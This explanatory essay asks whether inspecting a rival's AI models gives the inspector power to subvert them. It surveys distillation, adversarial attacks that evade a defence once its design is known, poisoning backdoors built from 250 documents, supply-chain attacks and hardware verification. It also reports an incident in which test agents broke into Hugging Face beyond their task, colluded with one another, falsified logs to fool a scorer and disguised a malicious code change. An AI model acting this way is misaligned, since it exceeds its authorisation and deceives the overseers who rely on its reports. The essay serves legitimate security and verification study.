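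In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the reasoning that its models keep hidden from users. The people behind it got at the reasoning by manipulating their interactions with the models, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

The US government has made broader accusations. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Some of the detail is doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.

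Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China rejects the accusations. It also reports that some foreign developers buy logs of other people's conversations with the models, which is hard to stop. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that the American companies are themselves accused of using other people's data without permission.

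Distillation isn't subversion, because it takes value from the host without making its system fail or misbehave. But it could help an attacker prepare for subversion by producing an imitation to practise on. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) makes this point about embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that search engines can compare passages. It describes cheap and accurate imitations of commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere, trained on those models' answers to queries. An attacker could use such an imitation to write passages that the original would rank too highly.

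It is less clear how well this would work for a large chatbot. Carlini and colleagues distinguish between a copy that performs as well as the original on some task and one that gives the same output for every input. Distillation aims mainly to match performance, but an attacker rehearsing on the copy needs something closer to identical outputs, or at least a copy that shares the original's flaws.

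Measures against copying can also hinder inspection. The three US agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers to users they suspect of distillation. An inspector who sent thousands of test questions from outside might get altered answers too, and would then be judging behaviour that ordinary users never see.

### A copy of the weights

Someone with the weights can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and use the result to choose the next change. Without the weights, they have to estimate these effects by trial and error through queries, as Smith and Ingram (2025) explain in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*. Simple programs that calculate these effects from the weights break image models' defences far more effectively than human experts do.

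Access to the weights has so far helped attackers less against language models than against image models. An attacker can make a pixel slightly darker but has to replace a token with a different one, and small changes in wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. One well-known method makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps to find a string of just 20 tokens.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues called attacks that calculate their changes from a model's weights "still unreliable" and generally recommended methods that work directly on text. They tried both approaches on a defence that adds a protective prompt. The weight-based attack succeeded 96 percent of the time, and a text-based attack that learned from the model's responses succeeded 98 percent of the time. Hoffman expected full knowledge of a model to make attacking it relatively straightforward, and this has been more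 accurate for image models than for language models.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker even without the model's weights. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON flags it as following instructions from the material it read. An automated attack with no information about MELON succeeded 76 percent of the time. Given the published description and the code, the attack learned to behave differently in the two runs and succeeded 95 percent of the time. An inspector who reads a host's security documents could pass the same kind of advantage to an attacker.

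A stolen copy of a model is probably most valuable for practicing attacks in private. The thief can try any number of attacks without the host seeing or limiting them, or closing the account. An inspector wants a copy for the same reason and may run the same tests. If the inspector finds an input that makes the model deceive its users, he has evidence that the model is unsafe and also a way to make it deceive them.

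The Go experiments give some idea of how much practicing on the exact target helps an attacker. Without further training, the adversary that beat KataGo won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It still planned its moves on the assumption that its opponents would reply as KataGo would.

The idea behind the attack transferred to other Go programs much better than the attacking program did. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to set up the ring himself. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also beat Leela Zero. Other players have since used the trick against several other programs. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it on a closed one.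 So a rival with no access to the host's weights might still rehearse on a similar public model.

Stolen copies also go out of date. As KataGo retrained on positions from the ring attack, the original adversary's results fell steadily, and the adversary lost all 50 games against one later version that searched only slightly ahead. After more training against that version, the adversary won 47 percent of games, even with KataGo searching much further. But the attackers could download every new version of KataGo to train against. A thief with one old copy of a secret model could not practise on its successor, so retraining after the theft would give the host some protection.

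### Changing the data, the weights or the machines

An intruder who gets in during a model's development can create a flaw instead of searching for one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how much training data an attacker must control to do this. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because developers train them on more text.

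Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). In the main comparison, each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

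The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the trigger raised the poisoned models' perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training tokens.

The pattern also held at a later stage of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more to the attack's success than the number of clean ones, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally.

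The experiments don't show that 250 documents would subvert one of today's leading models. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. They also did not test the backdoors a rival would probably want most, such as one that made an AI agent take harmful actions in particular situations, and these might need many more examples.

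An attacker may be able to poison a model without breaking in. Developers collect much of their early training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text developers take from Wikipedia. Fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, though researchers know less about how practical that would be. Read access could still help an attacker, because the host's data records would show which websites and contractors it relies on and what its filters remove.

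An attacker with write access inside a system has more control. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describe attackers changing a model's weights directly. They also explain that developers often compress a finished model to run on cheaper hardware, and that an attacker can exploit this step to change its behavior. Such attacks can be more practical than designing adversarial inputs if the attacker already has access to the computers involved.

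Attackers have also gained access through software that developers download. In late 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used tool for building AI models. Computers that installed the fake version sent out usernames, system files and other data. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Loading such a malicious model could run the attacker's code. An intruder who gets into training machines this way could steal a model or tamper with it.

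A host can detect some tampering by recording a digital fingerprint of its weights and later checking that the file still matches. This would not reveal a backdoor that predates the fingerprint, and testing might not either. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test of its inputs and outputs will find.

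An inspector may need to retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities, but this does not affect the system the host is using. Write access to the live model or its training pipeline is much more dangerous, and the inspector would learn little from it that they could not learn from a copy.

### How much danger does inspection add?

Read access is enough for some kinds of subversion. An inspector who only looks at a model may learn which inputs make it fail or how to get past its defences, and can use that knowledge later through an ordinary account. A host therefore can't make inspection safe just by stopping the inspector from changing anything.

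A host that refuses all inspection can still have its model subverted. Outsiders can attack the model through queries, hide instructions in documents its agents will read, and publish poisoned text where the host's data collectors may find it. This weakens the claim that inspection creates the danger. If a rival can already make a model misbehave 90 percent of the time from outside, showing the rival its weights adds little to that risk. Access to the weights adds more risk when the host keeps its model from the public or monitors users closely, and the host of a military system might do both.

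The experiments give only a rough idea of how much more an attacker can do with greater access. Nasr and colleagues did not run the same attack with and without the weights on every defence, and they warn against comparing success rates between defences. The Go results suggest that having an exact copy of the target helps an attacker a great deal, but Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The table lists what an inspector and an attacker can do with each level of access.

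| Access | What an inspector learns | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing text online | Nothing | A chance to poison training data or hide instructions in what the model reads |
| Queries | How the model responds | Attacks found by trial and error, copied abilities and some details of the architecture |
| Security documents and code | How the host protects the model | Attacks designed for those protections |
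| Training data and records, read only | What the developer taught | Knowledge of which sources to poison and which filters to avoid |
| A copy of the weights | What happens inside the model | Unlimited private rehearsal, and a way to calculate adversarial inputs |
| Write access to the live model or training pipeline | Little beyond what a copy shows | Backdoors, sabotage and possibly control of the system |

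## Can the inspected side tell inspection from preparation for an attack?

A host that finds someone in its systems can shut them out, replace stolen passwords and look for tampering without knowing why they came. But how it treats the other side afterwards depends on what it thinks they wanted, and the argument's third premise is that the host has no reliable way to find out. Most of the evidence about uninvited inspectors comes from break-ins at ordinary computer networks. The closest cases to invited inspection are in arms control.

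### What spies and saboteurs have in common

A spy and a saboteur both have to get into a network, learn its layout, gain access to more of it and avoid notice. They differ at the end, when the spy copies information and the saboteur changes or destroys something. A host that catches an intruder before then cannot tell from those steps which one it has caught.

Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that the intruder may not have chosen between spying and preparing an attack. A government may want access that it can use for either purpose, and then the host has no settled intention to discover. Lohn adds that the distinction matters less to the people defending the network, who have to repel both spies and saboteurs, than to the leaders and diplomats who must decide how to respond.

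One remaining clue is what the intruder leaves behind. Lohn thinks it is easy to overstate how similar offence and defence are. Nobody defends themselves by weakening a rival's encryption, planting flaws in its code or erasing the part of a disk that a computer needs to start up. If the inspected side finds software built for these purposes, it can be fairly sure that the intruder was preparing an attack. But skilled intruders often use the administrative tools already on the victim's computers and leave little of their own. AI could also make it harder to tell who wrote the code they do leave. Lohn notes that if Russian and Chinese hackers have the same AI model write their code, the code will be less useful for telling them apart, and either could have the model imitate someone else.

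The choice of target can be more revealing. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), published jointly with the NSA, the FBI and other partners, describes break-ins by Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the agencies say works for the Chinese state. Its targets were organisations mostly in communications, energy, transport and water, including some in Guam. The agencies called the choice of targets and the group's behaviour "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". A water utility, for example, holds few secrets that a foreign government would want. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was positioning itself to reach the computers that control physical equipment, so that China could disrupt them in a major crisis or a war with the United States.

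The length of the group's access was a weaker clue. OODA Loop's *US Says China's Volt Typhoon Hackers 'Pre-Positioning' for Cyberattacks Against Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports that the group had stayed in some networks unnoticed for more than five years. That fits a plan to attack in a future crisis, but it would also suit a spy who wants to keep listening.

US intelligence agencies repeated the judgement in their annual threat assessment in March 2025. China has denied the accusation. In April 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an indirect admission. Outsiders still can't check the classified evidence behind the judgement.

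In November 2024, however, the FBI and CISA described another Chinese campaign, a series of break-ins at American telephone companies, as espionage. The hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had taken customers' call records and some private communications of people in government and politics. Both campaigns targeted communications companies, so the agencies could not have distinguished them by the type of company alone.

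Even if the agencies are right about Volt Typhoon, China may have prepared for a war that it would rather avoid. The United States did something similar in Nitro Zeus, when it broke into Iran's infrastructure in case diplomacy failed. A host can sometimes work out what an intruder's access is for and still not know how likely the intruder is to use it.

AI may also weaken the timing clue. Lohn expects that if AI cuts the time needed to prepare an attack to days or hours, attackers will have less need to get in beforehand under the guise of espionage. An intruder who has been hidden for a long time would then more likely be a spy. This would not reassure the host much, because the spy could still easily use that access to attack, and the host might have only hours to react.

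### Questioning a captured agent

Lohn also considers how AI could make intentions easier to discover. An intruder might leave an AI agent in the host's network to make decisions on its own. If the host captured the agent, it could question it, or run it in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) to see whether it would do damage. The host could also test how the agent would respond to particular defences or provocations. Most malware can't reveal an intruder's intentions in this way, because a person elsewhere decides whether to do damage.

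But Lohn thinks this would help only if the attacker could not easily update the agent or replace it with a more aggressive one. Some agents might be unable to receive updates once inside a network, but he thinks defenders should generally assume that replacing an agent would be trivial. A host that found a captured agent harmless would still know nothing about the next one. Lohn therefore expects questioning to be more useful for working out afterwards what an agent was for than for predicting what its owner will do.

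Even if the inspected side has captured the agent, it might behave well in a sandbox because it recognised the sandbox, since current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. The agent might also belong to somebody innocent. Lohn warns that attackers could take over other people's agents by prompt injection. A hijacked agent could accurately describe its owner and original task without revealing who had sent it into the network.

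### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could attack software, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and had not meant them to reach the internet. The case is a rare chance to compare what a victim could tell about an AI intruder's purpose with what investigators later found, though the agents were not inspecting a rival.

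Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the victim's view on July 16, a few days after the attack ended. The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and could see that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried them out. It knew the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no sign of tampering in its public models and datasets, and had verified that its published software was clean. But it did not know which model the agents ran on, and it suggested no motive. It reported the incident to the police.

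Hugging Face learned from those checks what the intruder had done so far, but the intruder's access would have allowed much more damage. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had gained administrator-level control of one cluster of Hugging Face's computers and downloaded four private collections of code. An intruder preparing to sabotage the models that other developers download from Hugging Face might have left the same traces at that stage.

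OpenAI didn't know either until July 20, when it connected suspicious activity it had noticed the day before with Hugging Face. It published this on July 21. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that its agents had used, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. If Hugging Face had asked on July 16 whether the agents were OpenAI's, OpenAI could have said no in good faith. Rival governments sometimes set up hotlines to clear up incidents like this, but a hotline is of little use if the side responsible doesn't know what its own systems have done.

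Hugging Face learned more from records on a computer outside its network that the agents had used as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions. By then the company knew about OpenAI's test, and it inferred that the agents had wanted to cheat by stealing the solutions. The choice of target supported this inference, since the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the reconstruction, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do. That is a fair reading of the agent's actions, but a saboteur would also begin by finding out what it could do.

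A third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days that two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

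Wijk and colleagues inferred a different motive from these records. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, and many thought, often correctly, that their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. They believed the grading program would check how they had reached an answer and fail them for cheating, so they went to Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked. OpenAI had never put such a check in place. Nobody could have worked out from Hugging Face's logs that a mistaken belief about a grading program led to the attack.

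The agents did not all take part for the same reasons. Many that joined later recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their "peers". When hundreds of agents act together, there may be no single motive for the host to identify.

Even this unusually full evidence has gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions, mostly in small experiments. They did this to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found no sign that they were trying to fool people. The investigators had far more text than they could read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These analysts ran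 on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and often accepted the point of view of the agent they were studying. One analyst failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive when it proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent-looking description.

The investigators could not question the research model that had done most of the attacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away. They published their findings on August 26, about six weeks after the attack ended. They needed OpenAI's permission to see the transcripts, and OpenAI twice invited them back to look at more data, which led them to revise their account substantially. A host is unlikely to get such help from a hostile government, and would have only its own logs, perhaps some of the intruder's, and whatever explanation the other side chose to give. Schneier, a security expert,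 thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and in mid-July Hugging Face could not have ruled out that such a model was responsible.

### Inspectors with permission

Consent removes some of this uncertainty. The host knows who the inspectors are and when they are coming, and it can usually limit what they see. It still has to worry about how they will use what they learn and whether they have brought anything with them.

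Iraq had both worries in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq consented under pressure, because the ceasefire terms required it to accept the inspections. UNSCOM had no spies of its own and depended on governments for staff, equipment and tips about where to look.

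Iraq concealed its weapons programmes from UNSCOM's inspectors and did not admit to having produced biological weapons until 1995. With help from American and other intelligence services, the inspectors began listening to Iraqi radio traffic to learn how the concealment worked. Some of the organisations that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so what the inspectors learned could help someone find or overthrow him.

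In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used the UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. US officials said they had been helping UNSCOM do its job. Two months later, Barton Gellman reported in The Washington Post that American intelligence had spent three years placing agents and listening equipment among the UN teams to spy on Iraq's military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. If Gellman's account is right, Iraq could not have discovered the spying by questioning many of the inspectors, because they believed they were only looking for weapons and did not know they were helping to install the equipment.

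The information may also have helped with an attack. In December 1998, after UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating, the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, and UNSCOM never returned. The military analyst William Arkin wrote in The Washington Post that planners drew on what the inspections had revealed when they chose to strike the organisations that kept Saddam in power.

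Iraq had for years accused the American inspectors of spying, and had expelled them for a time in 1997. The accusation was partly true, but it was also convenient for a government with things to hide. When Iraq kept inspectors out of a presidential palace, they couldn't easily tell whether it was hiding weapons or protecting its leader's security arrangements from spies. Iraq had a similar problem, because it couldn't tell an honest inspection from spying.

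When the UN replaced UNSCOM with a new body at the end of 1999, it tried to fix this by employing the inspectors itself instead of borrowing them from governments. Anthropic and OpenAI have similarly chosen outside organisations, rather than each other, as their embedded evaluators. Such arrangements give the host some protection against inspectors who want to help a rival, but less against a rival that uses honest inspectors as cover.

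The Treaty on Open Skies, which came into force in 2002, included controls on the inspection itself. Members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites, but ordinary photographs could show detail no finer than about 30 centimetres on the ground. The host could examine the aircraft and its sensors before the flight and put its own people on board. Any member could obtain copies of the pictures, so a host could find out exactly what an inspector had recorded.

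In May 2020, the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, announced that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. He complained that Russia had restricted flights over some areas and said it appeared to be using pictures from its own flights to help it target critical infrastructure in America and Europe with conventional missiles. His statement gave no evidence for the targeting charge. Russia rejected the accusations, and its deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, said Washington was misrepresenting technical disputes as violations. The United States left that November, and Russia left a year later.

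The safeguards could not settle the argument, because they controlled how Russia took the pictures and not how it used them. A photograph of a power station or a port is the same whether an analyst uses it to check for military activity or to plan a strike. American critics of the withdrawal pointed out that Russian satellites could photograph the same places, so the flights may have added little to what Russia could already do. That would limit the harm from the access, but the host still would not know what the inspector intended.

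### Which clues would carry over to AI?

Breaking into a rival's AI laboratory would be weaker evidence of an intent to attack than Volt Typhoon's intrusions into American water systems were. Water systems hold few secrets, so American agencies suspected that the intruders were preparing an attack. A leading AI model is worth stealing for its commercial value alone, and a government might also want it for study, for military use or to prepare an attack, so an intrusion at an AI laboratory is consistent with almost any motive.

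What the intruder looked at inside the laboratory might be better evidence of its purpose. Someone worried about what a model will do should be interested in safety tests, training records and earlier versions of the model. Someone planning sabotage has more use for the systems that send new versions to customers, or for the names of contractors who supply data. These interests can overlap, since an inspector might also study the data suppliers to find out whether somebody else had poisoned the model. A saboteur who expected the host to examine the logs could also open some safety records to look like an inspector.

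If the intruder copied the weights, the host would learn almost nothing about motive from the theft, because the intruder would take the same file whatever the purpose. Anything that revealed the purpose would happen later on the intruder's own computers, where researchers might test the model for dangerous behaviour, practise attacks on it, or do both. The intruder might also decide only after the theft. For a host in this position, the third premise seems to hold almost completely.

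Queries from outside are nearly as ambiguous. An inspector who wants to know whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to ask it for that help, as an attacker would. When Hugging Face sent logs of the attack it was investigating to commercial AI models for analysis, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers. A developer can learn more from who is asking, how often and from how many accounts, but a covert inspector has as much reason as an attacker to hide all of that.

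Tampering is the best clue, because an inspector can experiment on a copy and has little reason to alter the live model or its training data. If the host finds that the model's weights no longer match their recorded fingerprint, or that someone has added poisoned examples to the training data, it has good reason to suspect subversion. It may also be able to infer what the intruder wanted from how the change affects the model's behavior.

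Still, some tampering has explanations other than preparation for an attack. A spy may alter logs to avoid detection or change a program to keep access. The agent that proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code belonged to a group that was mainly trying to find out how a test was scored. Changes to the weights or the training data are harder to explain away than changes to logs, but a well-made backdoor may also be much harder to find. If the host finds no changes, it still can't conclude that the intruder was harmless, since read access is enough for some attacks.

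An invited inspector is easier to watch. The host can record which files he opens, keep him away from the live system and compare the weights before and after his visit. These measures help keep the inspector to what the host agreed to, which Open Skies also did well. They do not control what the inspector remembers or whom he tells. A host could avoid that problem only by limiting what the inspector learns, as designers of nuclear inspection equipment have tried to do with devices that report only yes or no.

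## Can a rival AI be checked without gaining the power to change it?

A trained model is a file, and its owner can copy it exactly. This gives inspectors of AI an advantage over weapons inspectors, who have to examine the missile itself. The owner can give the inspector a copy to run, retrain or ruin without affecting the model in use. The inspector may still learn from the copy how to attack the original.

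The host, however, chooses which file to copy, so it could hand over a weaker or better-behaved model than the one it uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists obtaining the right model among the main difficulties when one country evaluates another's AI. The report's *Summary* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests requiring proof that the code and weights under test match those in training or deployment.

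### Matching the copy to the model in use

A host can detect tampering with its weights by using a fingerprint called a hash, a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from a good hash, or to build a second file with the same hash. A host can therefore give an inspector the hash of its weights without revealing them, and can't later pass off a different model as the one it hashed.

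The host first commits to the hash of the model it says it is using. It then hands over a copy, and the inspector checks whether the copy's hash matches. The next step, confirming that the machines doing the host's work hold weights with the same hash, is much harder. Without it, the host could commit to a harmless model, hand that model over and run a different one.

A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions and tools its developer gives it, so tests of the weights alone might miss some of that behaviour. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a scheme for rival states, proposes that developers commit to hashes of this surrounding software and of every checkpoint.

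If a system keeps learning, each update makes its previous hash out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Shavit for chips that would save the weights at intervals during training, hash them, and store the hashes or send them to a server the inspector trusts. Chips could do the same for a system that keeps learning after deployment. But the inspector could tell from a new hash only that the weights had changed. To find out whether the change mattered, the inspector would need to get a new copy and test it, and the system might change again before the tests were finished.

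### Security features on the chip

The most direct evidence of what a chip is running would come from the chip itself. A RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes how this might work. It draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been formally peer reviewed. The method depends on secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could record which model the chip used and sign a certificate with a secret key stored on the chip, where the host could not read or overwrite it. The inspector would check the signature and compare the model in the certificate with the one the host had committed to.

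A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let an inspector test a model without holding a copy. Both sides approve a program in advance and supply encrypted data. The chip then runs only that program and signs the result. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of the feature, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of these versions in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

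Baker and colleagues think these features are unlikely to be robust in the current and next generations of AI chips. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Software updates can fix some flaws, but usually not those in the hardware. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million leading AI chips would cost about $120 billion.

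An inspector may also distrust the company that designed or made the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection.

The problems so far affect the inspector, who might accept a forged certificate, but the host has a different worry. A chip's manufacturer normally decides which system software the chip will accept. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the inspector doesn't trust the manufacturer, it may be possible to transfer that authority to the inspector. The inspector would then decide what software runs underneath the host's models, which is close to having the write access that working on a copy avoids.

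### Network taps and sensors

Monitoring devices separate from the AI chips avoid some of these problems. Engineers could add them to existing data centres and choose their parts for security instead of speed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that would hash all traffic entering or leaving a data centre and send the inspector only the hashes. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, would give the host an identical copy of what the inspector received. The host could then recompute the hashes and confirm that the inspector had received nothing else.

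Later, the inspector would pick some of the hashes, and the host would have to produce the original traffic behind them, such as a customer's question and the model's answer. A separate group of computers would then run the committed weights on the question and check whether the answer matched. This would tie the hash to the running machines, because a host using a different model would have recorded answers that the committed model doesn't reproduce.

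The inspector doesn't have to check everything. If a fraction *p* of the host's records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record in *k* random checks is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If the host falsifies one record in a thousand, an inspector who checks 3,200 records has a 96 percent chance of finding a false one, however many records there are in total.

The gateway also has to stop the host from hiding messages in the traffic. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can normally choose, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. The new header values have to be random, but anyone who picked them alone could hide messages in them. So the host and the inspector each commit to a number, then reveal it, and the gateway combines the two. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust.

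Its largest remaining gap is that a host could hide information in the model's answers. Chips can round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so a replay has to tolerate small differences, which the host could use to encode data. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a host could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre with 200,000 AI chips in under three days. They think detailed records of how the chips processed each batch of requests could remove most of the variation.

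The gateway also puts the host at risk, because all of the data centre's outside traffic passes through it and it rewrites part of that traffic. A hidden flaw could corrupt the traffic or cut the connection. The host could watch the gateway's output through its own splitters, but it might notice a fault only after the damage had begun.

A sensor on a power cable is much less intrusive. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply to one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current during 23.4 hours of varied work. He used recordings of permitted work (answering queries or sitting idle) to set a program's baseline for normal current. He then tested whether the program could detect when the chip was training a model, even when the training was disguised.

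It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training. When Kimpson ran it continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Earlier programs had learned from examples of both training and permitted work. Kimpson cites one by Rahman and Tajdari that was 98 percent accurate overall but caught only 43 percent of training disguised in a way that its examples had not included.

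The weak point of Kimpson's method is the reference recording, which the inspector has to make on the host's own chips. If the host runs some training during that recording, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and miss hidden training later. Kimpson also used a single small model and did not test a host that adjusts its disguises to beat the detector.

The probe gives the inspector no way to change what the chip computes, but it also doesn't identify the model. It could show that a chip was training a model when the host had promised not to change its weights, but it couldn't show that the chip held the weights the host had committed to.

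A memory challenge could check what a machine holds in memory without giving the inspector the power to change it. The inspector asks for a randomly chosen piece of the data that the host says is there, and times the reply. If the machine has to fetch the data from elsewhere, it should answer more slowly. The working draft on low-trust verification says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody has yet shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

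A more invasive version of the memory challenge can also show that a machine holds nothing except what the host has declared. The inspector has the machine fill all its free memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then checks samples. The host has to let the inspection procedure write to its machines and interrupt their work, which could take tens of minutes for a group of servers.

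### Re-running parts of the training

Replaying a model's answers shows which weights produced them, but not how the host made those weights. To check that, the inspector could re-run parts of the training. The host saves checkpoints during training and records the data it used between them. The inspector picks a checkpoint at random, repeats the training from there on the recorded data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If the host secretly trained on something else in between, the result should differ from the saved checkpoint.

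A dishonest host might be able to fake records of training it never did. Baker and colleagues say detecting such fakes requires further tests that researchers still have to develop. Shavit, who proposed a version of this method for regulators, also left the design of secure and efficient protocols to future work.

The inspector needs somewhere to rerun the host's calculations. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that the inspector supplies and operates while the host controls what information leaves. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". The working draft tries to avoid the need for them by using three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. The groups release a result only if all three agree. Within each group, the fast AI chips that repeat the calculation never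 receive the host's claimed answer, so a compromised chip can't simply return it.

Re-running is the safest of these methods for the host's live system, because the cluster works on copies and doesn't need a connection to the machines in use. Its results may still be ambiguous, since a failed match could come from cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the checking software, according to the draft. Under its recommendations, both sides would agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch, because an inspector who treated every bug as a violation would soon wreck the agreement.

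### Hidden functions in the monitoring equipment

An inspector who installs devices in a rival's data centre could give them functions the host didn't agree to. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, someone could design network taps or sensors with hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

The first proposed countermeasure is for every party to use the same design, as simple as possible and open for anyone to study. A state that planted a flaw in the design would also install it in its own data centres, although it would know the flaw was there.

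Even if a design is good, the device in the rack may not match it. Baker and colleagues would therefore let the host oversee manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. These checks are more practical for a simple sensor than for the complex chips that might analyse its data.

They would also limit what the devices can communicate, often by keeping them off the internet. This would make it harder for a device to leak secrets and for the inspector to send a command to many devices at once, which could be used for sabotage. It would not stop a device built to fail on a particular date. The host would have to examine the device to find that kind of sabotage.

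Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these precautions would be difficult. The people who install and check the equipment could also tamper with something, so the paper suggests having the host's staff accompany them throughout, as hosts have done in nuclear inspections.

### Chips that refuse forbidden work

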